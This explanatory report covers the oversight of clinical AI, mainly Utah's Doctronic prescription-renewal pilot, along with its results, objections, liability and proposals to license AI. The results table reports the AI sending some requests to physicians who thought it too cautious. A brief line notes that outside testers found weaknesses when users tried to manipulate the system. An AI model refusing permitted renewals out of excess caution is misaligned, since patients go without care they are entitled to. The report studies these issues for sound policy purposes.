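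Override rates are ambiguous on their own, so monitoring has to cover errors too. Errors of omission take particularly long to find. Of the 886 patients the sepsis alarm doesn't flag, 4 have sepsis, so staff would have to read about 2,200 unflagged records to find ten missed cases. At ten minutes per record, this would take roughly 370 hours. A hospital could search for recorded sepsis diagnoses instead, but this would overlook patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

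Raz and colleagues propose shared registries in which companies, hospitals, patient groups and independent auditors would track how tools perform across different groups of patients. Small hospitals would probably benefit most. Raz and colleagues don't say who would fund the registries, but companies could pay a fee for each hospital that uses their tool. This would put the cost on those who profit from sales, though they would probably pass some of it on. The auditors should then answer to the registry, because a company that chose and paid its own auditor could pick a lenient one. Hospitals would still have to supply the data and act on the results.

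### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Some reformers would let AI act alone on narrow, low-risk tasks. Renewing a prescription is a plausible candidate, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out. Utah has been testing this with the company Doctronic.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah can set aside a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions, if the professional regulator agrees. The Doctronic agreement ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision. The agreement covered about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, but the AI couldn't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

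Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes how an AI system handles renewals. Patients verify that they are in Utah, and the system reviews their prescription history and asks them clinical questions. It then renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. Each renewal costs $4.

In the pilot's initial phase, a physician must authorise every renewal. The company could originally move to the next phase after 250 renewals in total, but the state now requires 250 in each drug group, as well as its own approval. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians will then review the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check a 10% sample.

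The latest published results cover the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and often thought the renewal was appropriate. At least one of the two physicians supported 97% of the AI's recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests where neither supported the renewal.

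These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The 97% is also somewhat inflated, because only the doubtful cases got a second review. The physicians judged each request from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists better record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

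About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But physicians were still authorising every renewal, so the lack of reports shows little about how safe the AI would be on its own. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, and outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

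Even 250 renewals per drug group is a modest test. If physicians found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. That might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

The pilot also shows why companies want less physician review. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each renewal, checking every renewal costs $7.50 each, almost twice the fee, while checking one in ten costs an average of 75 cents per renewal. The state says a company must gain nothing by sending fewer cases to physicians, but sending fewer would still reduce what the company spends on their time.

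### Objections to the pilot

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescribing pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the board's argument that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", including checks for side effects and new drug interactions. The state refused, pointing out that physicians were reviewing every recommendation, and later set up a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for physician oversight.

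The board is right that a renewal can be a real clinical decision, because a patient's kidneys, for example, may have got worse since the last prescription. But the fair comparison is with how clinicians renew prescriptions now, which may involve only a quick look at the record.

Another concern is who is responsible if errors injure patients. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability. The state says patients keep their usual legal remedies and the company must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. Once most renewals go out without a physician reading them, the named physician could become a "liability sink", someone held liable for the system's errors. The insurance should still make it easier for an injured patient to get compensation.

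The FDA's guidance treats a sepsis alarm as a device, even though a doctor can ignore it. But the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the case of a system designed to renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That system has gone ahead under state supervision. Sepsis is more urgent than a prescription renewal, which explains some of the difference, but a wrong renewal can also do serious harm.

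Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it first faced. Utah's programme as a whole has already moved beyond renewals. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to assess acne and prescribe any of eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly afterwards for the next 400, then review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The licensing board met the company before approval and chose a physician to oversee the reviews, which addresses one of the board's complaints about Doctronic. Although the likely side effects of acne creams are mild, choosing a treatment is a large step beyond renewing a doctor's prescription.

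### Licensing AI like a clinician

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI, TechTarget reports. Utah is considering a version in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the professional regulator would police it afterwards. The other three models in the state's slides are AI working under a physician's oversight, evidence from structured trials, and monitoring throughout an AI system's life.

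Licensing is appealing because an AI would have to work under supervision before practising independently, as a junior doctor does, and a regulator could withdraw that independence. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising on its own should meet standards as high as those for humans, but he doesn't think it can meet them.

A licence also works partly because a doctor fears losing her career. That threat would not deter an AI, and its company could replace a suspended model with a new one, so the penalty would have to fall on the company to have much effect. An updated model may also behave differently from the one that completed the residency, so the regulator would have to decide what it is licensing. Utah's agreements avoid some of this by covering one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. A licence could similarly cover one major version,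 but each new version would then need another period of supervised work, and someone would have to pay the supervising physicians.
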